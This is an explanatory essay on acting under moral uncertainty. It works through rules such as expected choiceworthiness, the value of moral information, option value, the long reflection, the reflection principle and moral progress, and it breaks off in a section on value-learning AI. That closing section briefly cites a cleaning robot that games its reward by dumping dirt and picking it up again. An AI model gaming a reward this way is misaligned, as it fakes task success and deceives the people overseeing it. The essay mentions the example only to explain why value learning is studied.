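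Weatherson argues that rules for acting under moral uncertainty rely on the wrong kind of motive. In his view, a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, and someone who cares about doing the right thing "as such" has made a fetish of morality. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. If Ruth cared about hens but not about whether she was acting wrongly, learning that some other act was wrong would give her no motive to avoid it. Weatherson also allows that someone may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might break the Golden Rule. But a person unsure whether an act would be cowardly or prudent already has to weigh one moral risk against another.

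Weatherson's other argument concerns self-interest. In his example, Bob can visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that seeing beauty is good for a person in itself. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes straight home, and infers that uncertainty about what is good for us doesn't affect what we should do. If so, moral uncertainty shouldn't affect it either.

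But if Bob spends a dull hour in a gallery, he gives up an hour he could have spent on something he enjoys. MacAskill and colleagues change the case so that Bob has two equally long and easy ways home, one of them past beautiful buildings. Taking that one then seems sensible. They also describe Charlie, who is fairly confident that only pleasure makes a life go well. He can plug into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but entirely fictional, without real friends or achievements. Even if he is right about pleasure, plugging in would be a foolish risk.

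Harman argues that if moral uncertainty affects what people should do, it seems that a sincere false belief could excuse terrible acts, yet Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain it was right. She thinks that believing that a wrong act is required is itself a way of not caring enough about what makes it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. But Susan has considered all the evidence she could get and is trying to avoid a serious wrong, so it would be unfair to blame her for choosing an option she knows is slightly wrong.

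Much of this dispute seems to rest on two senses of "ought". In one sense, Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial if chimpanzees count equally, and every rule for acting under uncertainty is compatible with this. But she doesn't know whether they count equally, so she can't use that advice, and in another sense she ought to split the vial. MacAskill and colleagues call a choice that is right in this second sense "appropriate" to avoid confusing the two.

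However, Harman is right that these rules have an important limit. A slaveholder who was completely certain that slavery was permissible could follow any of them and never free anyone. His conduct would be inappropriate under the rules only if they used the credences he ought to have had, given his evidence, instead of the ones he had. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which credences to use. That choice determines whether someone can make her conduct appropriate simply by refusing to doubt herself.

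### Uncertainty about the rule

Ruth may also be unsure which rule to follow. If she needs a further rule for that, she may be unsure of that one too, and so on without end. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli considers this regress one of the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can be unsure at any particular level without being unsure at every level. Doubts about the rule are one level above doubts about moral theories, and by the fourth level it is hard even to understand what the doubt is about. They suggest that Ruth go up the levels until she reaches a rule she is sure of, and follow that.

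This stops the regress, but only by allowing that some rule applies to Ruth whether or not she believes in it. A critic can then ask why we shouldn't stop at the bottom, with the rule "follow the true moral theory". MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody can avoid rules that apply regardless of belief, since even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" would apply to people who rejected it. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the better reason not to stop there is practical. Ruth doesn't know whether hens matter, so she can't follow the true moral theory on them, but she can still calculate expected choiceworthiness.

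She may not have to settle on one rule, since several often agree. For a choice between chicken and a vegetarian meal, they give the following results.

| Rule | Credence in equality needed to rule out chicken | Ruth at thirty (10%) | Ruth at forty (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 50% | Chicken | Vegetarian |
| Variance voting | 50% | Chicken | Vegetarian |
| Expected choiceworthiness, animals raised | 0.9% | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |
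| Expected choiceworthiness, humans lowered | 98.9% | Chicken | Chicken |

At forty, Ruth should order the vegetarian meal unless she lowers the value of human welfare, and the way she changed her mind gives her no reason to do that. At thirty, the rules ruled out chicken only if she raised the value of animal welfare. She would have had to decide how much weight to give a view she thought was probably false.

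## How much is further moral inquiry worth before acting?

At thirty, Ruth could have studied the ethics of eating animals before deciding how much weight to give a view she thought was probably false. Whether this would have been worth her time depends on how likely it was to change what she ate and how much that change would have mattered. MacAskill and colleagues adapt a standard method from decision theory to quantify the value of this kind of study.

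### The value of moral information

Decision theorists usually apply the method to facts. Jonny has fifty ice creams to sell tomorrow at a profit of $1 each, and he can rent a stall by the beach for $10. He will sell all of them if it is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely. If he rents the stall, his expected profit is 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. If he could learn the weather first, he would rent the stall only if it were going to be sunny, and his expected profit would be 0.5 × $40 = $20. A perfect forecast is therefore worth $5 to him.

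The forecast is worth $5 only because it might predict rain, since a forecast of sun would not change what he does. If he would rent the stall either way, the forecast would be worth nothing. He should pay at most $5 for it, though it may cost far less.

The same calculation applies to moral questions:

Value of moral information = expected choiceworthiness of the decision made with it − expected choiceworthiness of the decision made without it

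Susan, the doctor who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a person's, would gain little from finding out. If she knew, she could achieve a value of 50 or 100 with her vial, depending on which view was correct, or 75 on average. She already expects 73.5 from splitting the vial, so the answer is worth only 1.5. If she could not split it, her best option would have an expected value of 50, and the answer would be worth 25.

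A good compromise between moral theories can make moral inquiry less urgent. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* describes a case in which one theory requires people to fill the universe with happy beings and another requires them only to preserve humanity. They could nearly satisfy both by keeping a small region for humans. But if two theories each require the whole universe for something different, people have to choose between them, and choosing wrongly would be catastrophic.

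### Nets or hens

In MacAskill and colleagues' main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to donate. Every $100 given to a malaria charity would provide one extra year of healthy life, or 100,000 healthy years in total. Every $100 given to a campaign against caged eggs would keep 3,800 hens out of cages for about a year, or 380 million hens in total. The leader is 99% certain that keeping hens out of cages has no value. She has 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen, which would make the campaign worth 3.8 million healthy years.

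The campaign's expected value is 1% of 3.8 million, or 38,000 healthy years, so she should pay for the nets. She would still do so if she learned for certain that the hens' conditions don't matter. She thinks there is a 1% chance she would learn that they do matter, in which case she would fund the campaign instead and gain an extra 3.7 million healthy years. Perfect information is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years, as many as $3.7 million spent on nets would provide. If she had to pay for the information out of the $10 million, she should spend up to $2.7 million on it and donate the rest.

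She can't get perfect information, but she could find out which view most philosophers favour. Let *r* be the chance that the majority is right, whichever view is correct.

1. There is a 1% chance that hens matter, and the majority will then support them with probability *r*. There is a 99% chance that they don't, and the majority will then support them by mistake with probability 1 − *r*.
2. If she follows the majority when it supports hens, she gives up the 100,000 healthy years from the nets. In return she gets 3.8 million if hens matter and nothing if they don't.
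3. Her expected gain is 0.01*r* × 3,800,000 − [0.01*r* + 0.99(1 − *r*)] × 100,000, which simplifies to 136,000*r* − 99,000 healthy years.
4. If this figure is negative, she should buy the nets whatever the philosophers think, and their opinion is worth nothing to her.

| Reliability of the majority | Her credence in hens if it supports them | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
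| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 80% | 3.9% | $1.0 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | Nothing |

For a reliability of 75%, the formula gives exactly 3,000 healthy years, or $300,000. The book gives $298,860 because it rounds her new credence to 2.94%. The value falls to zero when reliability drops to about 73%. She should switch to the campaign only if her credence in hens rises above about 2.6% (100,000 ÷ 3,800,000), and a less reliable majority could not raise it that far.

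The same information could be worthless to someone with a different starting credence. If Ruth ran the foundation and was 60% confident in the higher value for hens, she would fund the campaign. Even if a 90% reliable majority disagreed with her, her credence would fall only to about 14%, and she should still fund it.

The value of further inquiry also depends on how a person handles moral uncertainty. If the leader followed My Favourite Theory, she would ignore hens until her credence that they matter morally passed 50%. The philosophers would then have to be more than 99% reliable for their opinion to be worth anything to her.

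### How reliable is moral inquiry?

MacAskill and colleagues choose 90% for the sake of the example. Nobody has measured how often most philosophers are right about morality, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a list of correct answers. The experiments on order and wording tested only philosophers' quick judgments. A reasonable person could put the figure at 70% and conclude that the leader should spend nothing on the question, or put it at 90% and conclude that the leader should spend more than $2 million.

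MacAskill and colleagues suggest using experience to estimate roughly how much further study is worth. Someone who has studied ethics before can ask how many months she spent on it, how often she changed her mind, and how much better her decisions became. However, frequent changes may only show that she is overconfident in each new argument she meets, an objection they credit to the philosopher Christian Tarsney. They agree that this happens, but reply that overconfidence, self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both points are plausible, and together they make it very uncertain how reliable moral study is. A person's record shows how easily arguments move her, but it shows how reliable those arguments are only if she can tell which changes were improvements.

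Two sources can be useful together even if each is too weak to use alone. Suppose the leader can consult two groups of philosophers, each 70% reliable, whose errors are independent. If both groups support hens, her credence rises to about 5% and she should fund the campaign. Consulting both is therefore worth about $0.9 million, although consulting either alone is worth nothing. But philosophers read the same books and teach one another, so she may struggle to find two groups whose errors are independent.

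She could also investigate how reliable philosophers are. If she thinks the majority of them is equally likely to be 90% reliable or no better than a coin toss, she should treat the majority as 70% reliable and ignore it. Finding out which is true would give her an even chance of having a source worth $2.3 million, so the investigation would be worth about $1.2 million. Anyone who funds moral philosophy therefore has a good reason to spend some of the money testing its methods.

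Inquiry takes time as well as money. Sophie, another of the book's examples, can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save a hundred strangers. She is 95% confident that helping her family is a hundred times as important as helping strangers, and 5% confident that the two are equally important. If studying ethics would make her certain of the answer, she should be willing to spend more than sixteen years of a forty-year career on it. MacAskill and colleagues do not advise her to study for that long, because a few years might teach her most of what she needs, and by starting late she could lose the most productive years of her career.

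They also argue that moral research is one of society's most important priorities. They estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its output on studying what people ought to do. They concede that the typical moral philosopher may have almost no influence, but a few have had a great deal, such as John Stuart Mill, who influenced the campaign for women's votes, and Peter Singer, who helped start the animal rights movement. But influence can also do harm. Their list includes Karl Marx, and people who disagree about communism will disagree about whether his influence counts for or against moral research.

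### Can free evidence make a decision worse?

The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 about evidence that costs nothing. It implies that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at such evidence before choosing:

Σ P(E) × [value of the best option given E] ≥ value of the best option now

P(E) is the probability of finding evidence E, and the sum covers everything she might find. Any option open to her now will still be open after she looks. If the evidence makes another option seem better, she expects to gain by switching, and otherwise she can do what she would have done anyway.

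Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. Someone who can win $1 or lose $2 on either horse should not bet. But if one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain and the other has the same chance in sunshine, she should check an accurate weather report and then bet on the likelier winner. Her expected profit is then 25 cents. She may still lose, as the theorem concerns only what she can expect beforehand.

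Further moral inquiry often has a downside, even if it is only delay. A driver should brake for a red light without first gathering more evidence. In the foundation example, children may die of malaria while the leader reads philosophy. And if Ruth knows she will order the chicken whatever she reads, reading will take up her afternoon and cannot improve her choice.

The theorem also assumes that a person is certain she will respond to the evidence correctly, and Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. He describes Ann, who can watch one toss of a possibly biased coin before betting on the next. If she responds sensibly, she will place a moderate bet with an expected value of a third of a dollar. But she may read too much into a single toss and place a reckless bet with an expected value of minus $2. If she thinks the chance of this is greater than one in seven, she should not watch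 the toss.

The foundation's leader could make a similar mistake. If the philosophers are only 60% reliable but she believes they are 90% reliable, she will move the money whenever they support hens. The formula then gives 136,000 × 0.6 − 99,000 = −17,400 healthy years, so asking them loses the equivalent of $1.7 million, even if they charge nothing.

True information can mislead if someone has selected it to persuade. An egg company might show Ruth accurate films of its most contented hens. The films could do her no harm if she allowed for how the company had chosen them, but if she doubts her ability to do that, she may have a good reason not to watch. This reasoning is dangerous, because a slaveholder could have used it to avoid reading abolitionists. Ruth would usually do better to hear the other side as well, or to decide beforehand how much a film should change her mind.

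*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem can also fail for people without exact credences, under the leading theories of how such people should decide. Few people have an exact credence in any moral theory, so this exception may be common.

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds a further problem for people who are unsure how much risk to accept. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or stake it on a coin toss that could win her a mug worth 96. The toss is worth 48 on ordinary expected value, but only 24 on a risk-averse theory. She thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her for free which one is.

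| Option | Ordinary expected value | Risk-averse theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake the sticker | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

If Rita maximises expected choiceworthiness by averaging these scores, she should stake the sticker without asking, which seems absurd. The scores for asking are low because each theory's score also covers what she would do if the other theory were correct. Russell proposes scoring her choice by each theory only in the case where that theory is correct. Asking then scores (48 + 32) ÷ 2 = 40 and is the best option. The calculation for the foundation already works this way, since it counts the benefit to hens only in the case where hens matter.

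This remedy has a drawback. Risk-averse theories sometimes advise people to refuse free information about ordinary facts because it might mislead them. Russell proves that if Rita thinks such a theory might be correct, she cannot always welcome both moral and factual information. *Key points of my thesis* reports mathematical conditions under which information is valuable to people who are unsure how to make decisions, but expresses doubt that they apply to real choices. These puzzles give Ruth little reason to avoid reading about hens. The time it would take and the chance of trusting a bad argument are more serious concerns.

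### Keeping options open

If a choice is hard to undo, it may be better to put it off until more information arrives. *Option value* is the extra value of being able to decide later.

Suppose a town council wants to drain a marsh that is the only home of a species of frog. The councillors are 80% confident that a species has no value in itself, in which case draining the marsh is worth 10. They are 20% confident that it does, in which case draining is worth −30. Leaving the marsh alone is worth 0. The expected value of draining it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so if they had to decide today, they should drain it.

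But the council can drain the marsh later, whereas it cannot bring back the frogs. If the councillors expected to know in ten years whether the species has value in itself, they could wait and drain the marsh only if it has none. Waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus any loss from the delay, so they should wait if that loss is less than 6. If they expected an answer that was only 90% reliable, the loss would have to be less than 4.6. If they expected to learn nothing, they would have no reason to wait.

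Waiting closes off some options. If the foundation holds its $10 million for a year, it can still choose between nets and hens, but it cannot help the children who die or the hens that spend their lives in cages before then. The value of waiting also depends on who will decide later. If the next council cares only about its friends in the building trade, it will drain the marsh whatever anyone has learned about species.

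### The long reflection

Some philosophers want all of humanity to wait in this way. *Quotes about the long reflection* describes the long reflection as a period, perhaps thousands of years long, in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value before making an enormous and irreversible decision, such as whether to settle other stars. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes starting it once humanity is safe from extinction and similar disasters. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects estimates of its length, which range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

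The case for waiting resembles the case for leaving the marsh alone. If people could live among the stars for a billion years, waiting ten thousand years would use up about 0.001% of that time. Even a slightly better idea of what to do there could be worth more than the time lost.

Hanson strongly disagrees. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* considers the idea untenable without good answers to three questions: whether humanity could reach such a period, could sustain it, and would then discover the best future.

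Sustaining the pause looks especially hard. A single group that left to settle the stars could end it for everyone, so somebody would need the power to stop every such group for thousands of years. Whoever held that power might use it to make their own values very hard to revise. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* also warns that a long reflection would give people who don't care about morality more time to seize power. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of this each year would add up to about 63% over ten thousand years, which is much worse than losing 0.001% of the available time.

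Even undisturbed reflection might not settle the main questions. The same essay expresses hope that new facts, such as how to compare the experiences of different beings, could resolve most moral disagreements. But its author cannot see how any fact could show that only experiences matter, or that equal experiences matter equally whoever has them. The second claim bears directly on how much a hen's suffering counts, so people might still disagree about that after ten thousand years of reflection.

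A more modest policy would be to act and inquire at the same time, delaying only irreversible choices. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises a related doubt about dividing humanity's future into two distinct stages. The more modest policy needs no world authority to stop people from doing most of what they want, though someone would still have to prevent the irreversible choices. Ruth can follow it when deciding whether to eat chicken. If she gives up chicken and later concludes that hens don't matter, she will have missed some enjoyable meals, but she can start eating it again. If she keeps eating chicken and later concludes that they do matter, she can stop, but she can't undo the suffering of the hens she has already eaten.

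## How can someone unsure about morality tell progress from drift?

The case for waiting depends on a later opinion being better than the present one. In ten years, Ruth might have come to think that hens don't matter by studying the question, or by marrying a poultry farmer and getting used to the sheds. She can't check her later view against the correct answer, so she has to judge it by how she reached it.

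### Trusting a later self

The *reflection principle* is the claim that people should trust the opinions they expect to hold later. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) explains it with the example of a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, even though his own rules will lead him to announce less than 20% in the morning, whatever data arrive overnight. He could have worked this out in the evening, so he should not have announced 50%.

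In its general form, the principle requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. For people with exact credences, van Fraassen derives a stronger version:

Credence in A now, given that one's later credence in A will be *x* = *x*

If Ruth learned at thirty that at forty she would be 60% confident that animal suffering matters greatly, she should become 60% confident at once. It follows, as in Bayesian learning, that her present credence should equal the average of the credences she may hold later.

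Ruth cannot tell learning from drift by the average of her possible later credences alone. If coin tosses moved her credence up and down by equal steps, that average would still be her present 10%. But finding out that she would reach 60% would give her no reason to change her credence now, because the coin tosses have nothing to do with hens. She should therefore ask whether knowing her later view, and how she will come to hold it, would give her a reason to adopt it now.

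Asking this question can help Ruth at thirty and Ruth at forty agree. If Ruth at thirty had known only that her credence would rise to 60%, she might have kept it at 10% and given the change a 10% chance of being an improvement. If she had also known that she would change her mind by comparing pigs with dogs and finding no relevant difference, and had trusted herself to make the comparison properly, she should have raised that chance to 60%, the figure she gives at forty. If she had known instead that a salary would change her mind, she should have stayed at 10%.

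Van Fraassen applies the same reasoning to values. A boy called Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would trade three marbles for one block today and give nine blocks to get the marbles back next year. He would end up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, though each trade would seem fair to him at the time. Van Fraassen no longer bases his case on such arguments, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that the matching argument about bets shows only self-doubt. Someone who expects to reason badly tomorrow may lose money to a clever gambler, but her expectation may still be correct.

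Philosophers still disagree about the betting argument. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the disagreement to whether people who are unsure of their own credences still reliably act on them. Most people are probably unsure of their credences about morality, so the forecaster gives Ruth a better reason than the bets do to take the principle seriously.

### Drugs, pressure and fatigue

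Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample to the principle. In one, from the philosopher David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take LSQ should not become 99% confident now. Pressure and exhaustion can have a similar effect. If Ruth expects to agree with her in-laws about hens by the end of a long, tense Christmas, that is no evidence that they are right.

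Van Fraassen denies that such cases are exceptions to the principle. He thinks someone who imagines herself repeating what a hypnotist has planted in her mind is not imagining an opinion of her own, so the principle does not apply. He finds fear, fatigue and alcohol harder to classify, because a man who has drunk a bottle of wine with dinner does seem to have an opinion about whether he can drive home.

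His other defence is that people are responsible for how they change their minds. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical. She is not a materialist, but her diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, and discount any new sympathy for materialism, rather than simply predict her conversion as she might predict that her hair will turn grey. If the deficiency left her unable to do this, what she said would not express a considered opinion.

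Ruth has to sort her possible future opinions whether these cases are exceptions to the principle or fall outside it. The advice to resist a bias one can foresee is useful but probably too optimistic, because the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to consider both sides were no less prone to order effects than the others.

Briggs proposes a qualified principle that applies only to someone who is certain that her future evidence will be true and that she will respond to it as Bayes' theorem requires. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

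Credence in A now, given that one's later credence in A will be *r* = *r* − *D*

*D* is the amount by which a person expects *r* to exceed the credence that her evidence will then support. Suppose that Ruth, at thirty, is about to join the company that sells meat substitutes. She thinks that if she ends up at 60%, good arguments and her salary are equally likely to be the cause. Her evidence would support 60% in the first case and still only 10% in the second, an average of 35%, so *D* is 25 percentage points. If she learns at thirty that she will reach 60%, she should therefore move to 35%. She can use the same calculation at forty if she can't tell whether arguments or her salary changed her mind.

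Moral change is often harder to assess than this, because it can alter a person's standards as well as her opinions. In another of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. She should ignore that later view if she thinks the university would impair her judgment. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she now misses, she should defer to the later view, and if she expects some of each, she should move part of the way toward it.

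A year at an animal sanctuary could affect Ruth in any of these ways. The reflection principle doesn't determine which, so she still needs a view about which experiences improve moral judgment. That question is easier than how much hens matter, and people who disagree about hens may agree that exhaustion makes judgment worse.

The principle is also harder to justify in ethics than in weather forecasting. Spohn (2023) limits his treatment of it to empirical claims because he thinks his methods do not suit formal subjects. Briggs's proof assumes that a coherent person is certain of every necessary truth. If basic moral truths are necessary, as many philosophers think, a perfectly coherent Ruth would never have been unsure of them, so the proof does not show that her moral credences must obey the principle. It still seems reasonable for her to follow it, just as an accountant who learned that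 careful checking would convince her of a total should accept that total now, even though arithmetical truths are necessary too.

### The Russian nobleman

*Persons and Promises* (Futility Closet, 2016) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who refuses to trust his later self. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. His ideals are essential to him, he tells her, and if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

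The nobleman in Parfit's case has to decide whether a later change of mind would be learning or drift. Parfit was mainly interested in personal identity, and *Parfit and the Russians* explains that he used the case to show that his account of what a person is has consequences for promising.

The nobleman has one good reason to distrust his later views, since he expects to lose his ideals at about the time when losing them would make him rich. The reason he gives his wife, that his ideals are essential to him, is much weaker, because an ideal can be essential to someone and still be wrong. A young landowner devoted to serfdom could have made his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, and if he later saw that serfdom was wrong, we would hope that she broke her word. The appeal to identity is also a problem for the nobleman's plan, because if losing his ideals would really turn him into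 someone else, the land he is giving away belongs to another man.

The promise also binds him equally whether he changes his mind through corruption or through learning. Suppose he visits the estates, finds that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, and wants to delay the gift until he has set up a bank for them. His wife would have to refuse. Ulysses had a better arrangement, since his crew tied him to the mast only until the ship had passed the Sirens.

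The nobleman could instead have asked his wife to consent only if his new reasons would have persuaded him before he owned anything. She would then have to judge his reasons, and he may argue very well because his fortune is at stake. She could ask the peasants what they thought of the bank.

Ruth could do something similar without making a promise to anyone. She could write down today which discoveries should change her mind about hens, such as good evidence that they feel very little, and which influences should not, such as a new husband. If she goes back to eating chicken at fifty, the list will help her check her explanation for the change. She might have good reasons she never thought to list, so she should treat the list as evidence, not a rule.

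### Do later generations deserve the same trust?

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defends his proposal that people should make choices that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Critics had asked why anyone should care. They argued that future people will condemn us because their views differ from ours, just as we condemn our ancestors, and that we call the growing acceptance of homosexuality progress only because we judge it by today's standards.

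Karnofsky says later moral views deserve deference only if they have "improved" and not just "changed". He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after more reflection and learning. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective but thinks he can cultivate.

This answers the charge that he would follow any future fashion. But he leaves it to his readers to decide which changes count as improvements, and he expects most of them to agree about homosexuality. This is little help to someone who is unsure whether a particular change was an improvement.

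Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who discussed the post with Karnofsky, thinks a person can usually defer to her later self, because she will probably have learned more and is unlikely to have been brainwashed. He doubts that people should defer to later societies in the same way, pointing out that even a random walk looks like progress when judged from its endpoint.

In a model he admits he has just made up, a moral belief may spread because it sounds good and feels good to hold, helps people solve practical problems, makes them happier, or leads them to have more children. In a poor farming village, a noble-sounding belief that ruined the harvest would not last long. A rich society can survive such beliefs, so its morality may drift towards whatever sounds good.

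That drift could still produce real improvements, and Kokotajlo suggests that the acceptance of gay people might be one. He worries that a process can produce good changes for a while and then bad ones. In the same way, a liking for sweet things led our ancestors to ripe fruit but now leads many people to eat too much sugar. If the model is right, the moral gains of the last century are weak evidence about how morality will change in the next.

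Nobody has tested the model, and the polls that Strimling and colleagues analysed fit it about as well as they fit a more optimistic explanation. Arguments about harm and fairness may have won support because they really were better or only because they sounded that way. Kokotajlo says that he would defer heavily to the conclusions of a process he trusted, but that he does not know which past changes came from such a process.

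### Robust and expected progress

Even when nobody knows why a society changed, a person can judge the result by every moral theory she finds credible. We can call the change *robust progress* for her if all those theories rank the later state above the earlier one, and *expected progress* if the theories' average score, weighted by her credence in each, is higher for the later state.

Consider an invented example. Over fifty years a country grows rich and moves its farm animals into crowded sheds. A historian has a credence of 0.6 that only human welfare matters, 0.2 that the welfare of all sentient beings matters, and 0.2 that respect for persons matters most. On a scale that she thinks fits all three theories, the change scores +10 for human welfare, −40 for all sentient welfare and +5 for respect:

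0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) + 0.2 × 5 = 6 − 8 + 1 = −1

The change was therefore an expected decline. Her colleague agrees about all the scores, but his credences are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.2:

0.65 × 10 + 0.15 × (−40) + 0.2 × 5 = 6.5 − 6 + 1 = +1.5

For him it was expected progress. If both historians keep a credence of 20% in respect, the total is positive whenever their credence in the importance of all sentient welfare is below 18%. Few people know their credences that precisely, so neither historian should be confident in the overall verdict.

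They can make more headway by dividing the change into parts. Suppose the country could have grown almost as rich without the sheds, and that their main benefit was cheaper meat.

| Change | Human welfare | All sentient welfare | Respect | First historian's total | Second historian's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity and sheds together | +10 | −40 | +5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Prosperity alone | +9 | +9 | +5 | +8.2 | +8.2 |
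| Adding the sheds | +1 | −49 | 0 | −9.2 | −6.7 |

Both historians can call the prosperity alone robust progress without settling which theory is correct. Adding the sheds was an expected decline for both, and would remain one unless their credence in the sentient theory fell below 1.6%. They disagree only about the two changes combined. But they can separate the changes only if the country could have had one without the other. If cheap meat had fed the workers who built the factories, the second row would describe a country that could not have existed.

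Robust progress is a demanding standard, because a change fails it if even one theory someone has credence in ranks the change as worse. Ending the torture of convicts in front of crowds would probably rank higher on all three of the historians' theories. But if one of them had even a 0.1% credence in the old idea that terrible punishments restore a cosmic order, the change would no longer be robust progress for her. She could instead report that 99.9% of her credence favours the change. Similarly, 60% of the first historian's credence favours adding the sheds and only 20% is against it. These figures are informative, but they ignore how much is at stake.

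Expected progress fits well with the reflection principle. Because the weighted total is linear in credences, a historian who obeys the principle must expect her later total, on average, to equal her present one. Suppose the first historian thinks further study is equally likely to raise her credence in the sentient theory to 0.25 or lower it to 0.15, with the human theory losing or gaining the difference. Her total for the whole change would become −3.5 or +1.5, which average to her present total of −1. If she is sure she will come to approve of the change but does not approve of it now, she must expect something other than learning to change her mind.

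These standards concern results, so a society can make robust progress through drift. People should welcome that progress, but they have no reason to expect the same causes to produce more of it.

### A list made in the present

One objection is that the theories people consider depend on when they live. An English magistrate in 1700 might have divided his credence among obedience to God, loyalty to the king and the good order of households. A law giving masters more power to beat disobedient servants could have ranked higher than the existing law on all three, and he would have called it robust progress.

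The historians can partly allow for this by reserving credence for theories that nobody has thought of. Suppose the first historian reserves 10% and shrinks her other credences in proportion. Her total for prosperity and sheds together is then −0.9 plus a tenth of the unknown theory's score. A score above +9 would reverse her verdict on the two together, but it would take a score above about +83 to reverse her verdict on adding the sheds. So her clearer judgments can hold despite a fair amount of doubt about whether her list of theories is complete, unless, on the missing theory, the stakes are very large.

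This would have helped the magistrate less, because he should have given the equality of servants far more than a small share of his credence. Buchanan and Powell explain how a society can hide such an omission from its members. If it bars women from all but the most basic education, women have little chance to show what they can do, so everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less rational than men. People who list moral theories in those conditions will probably leave out or underrate the ones that imply the conditions are wrong.

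Buchanan and Powell conclude that people can best judge whether human rights are progress where those rights are already partly in force. A defender of any regime could say that people have to live under it to appreciate it, but education and free speech also help people find evidence against the system that provides them. The magistrate's law, by contrast, would have made it more dangerous for servants to tell him that he was wrong.

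Making the theories vaguer is a less promising remedy. A theory that values "whatever makes lives go well" may never go out of date, but it cannot rank the sheds until someone decides whose lives count. Buchanan and Powell make a similar complaint about ideal societies: an ideal abstract enough to avoid the prejudices of its time fits many concrete societies, and people have to choose one before the ideal can guide their actions.

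The magistrate might also have done better to compare his view directly with a rival, as Taylor and MacIntyre recommend, and ask which could explain the other's mistakes. But this comparison needs an existing rival, so it cannot reveal a theory that nobody has yet proposed.

### Scores on a common scale

The other objection is that the historians' scores assume a common scale, which again raises the problem of finding an exchange rate between theories. This doesn't affect robust progress, which requires only that each theory rank the two states, but it does affect expected progress. If the first historian scales down all the sentient theory's scores by an eighth, −40 becomes −35 and her total for the whole change rises from −1 to 0. Nobody could defend an exchange rate precise enough to support her original verdict.

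The historian can sensibly report how far the exchange rate could change before her verdict did. Adding the sheds remains an expected decline even if she divides the sentient theory's scores by sixteen. That is a much wider margin, but the two exchange rates for Ruth's chicken dinner differed by a factor of 10,000. So she still needs some reason to think her rate is roughly right, such as how she came to care about animals.

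Without such a reason, she cannot say whether the sheds made things worse overall, but she could still recognise some improvements to them. If farmers found a way to house hens that was slightly cheaper and much less cruel, it would be better under the theories about human welfare and sentient welfare at any exchange rate, and probably acceptable under the theory about respect for persons.

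## How do value-learning systems represent moral uncertainty?

Researchers who build AI systems face a version of Ruth's problem, because a system that acts for people may have to act on moral views that nobody is sure of. In *value learning*, designers build a system that infers its goals from human choices, judgements or texts, partly because people are bad at writing down what they want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt may get the most reward by dumping the same dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

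Suppose Ruth, at thirty, has a robot that does her shopping. It could learn her values in three steps.

1. It records her choices. She buys eggs from caged hens, although free-range eggs cost only $1 more.
2. It looks for a *reward function*, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain those choices. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. Several functions may fit, since Ruth might care only about price, or might care about hens but not enough to pay $1.
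3. It buys whatever has the highest expected score, given how likely each function is.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The robot can be unsure what Ruth wants. It could find out more by offering her free-range eggs for an extra 50 cents.

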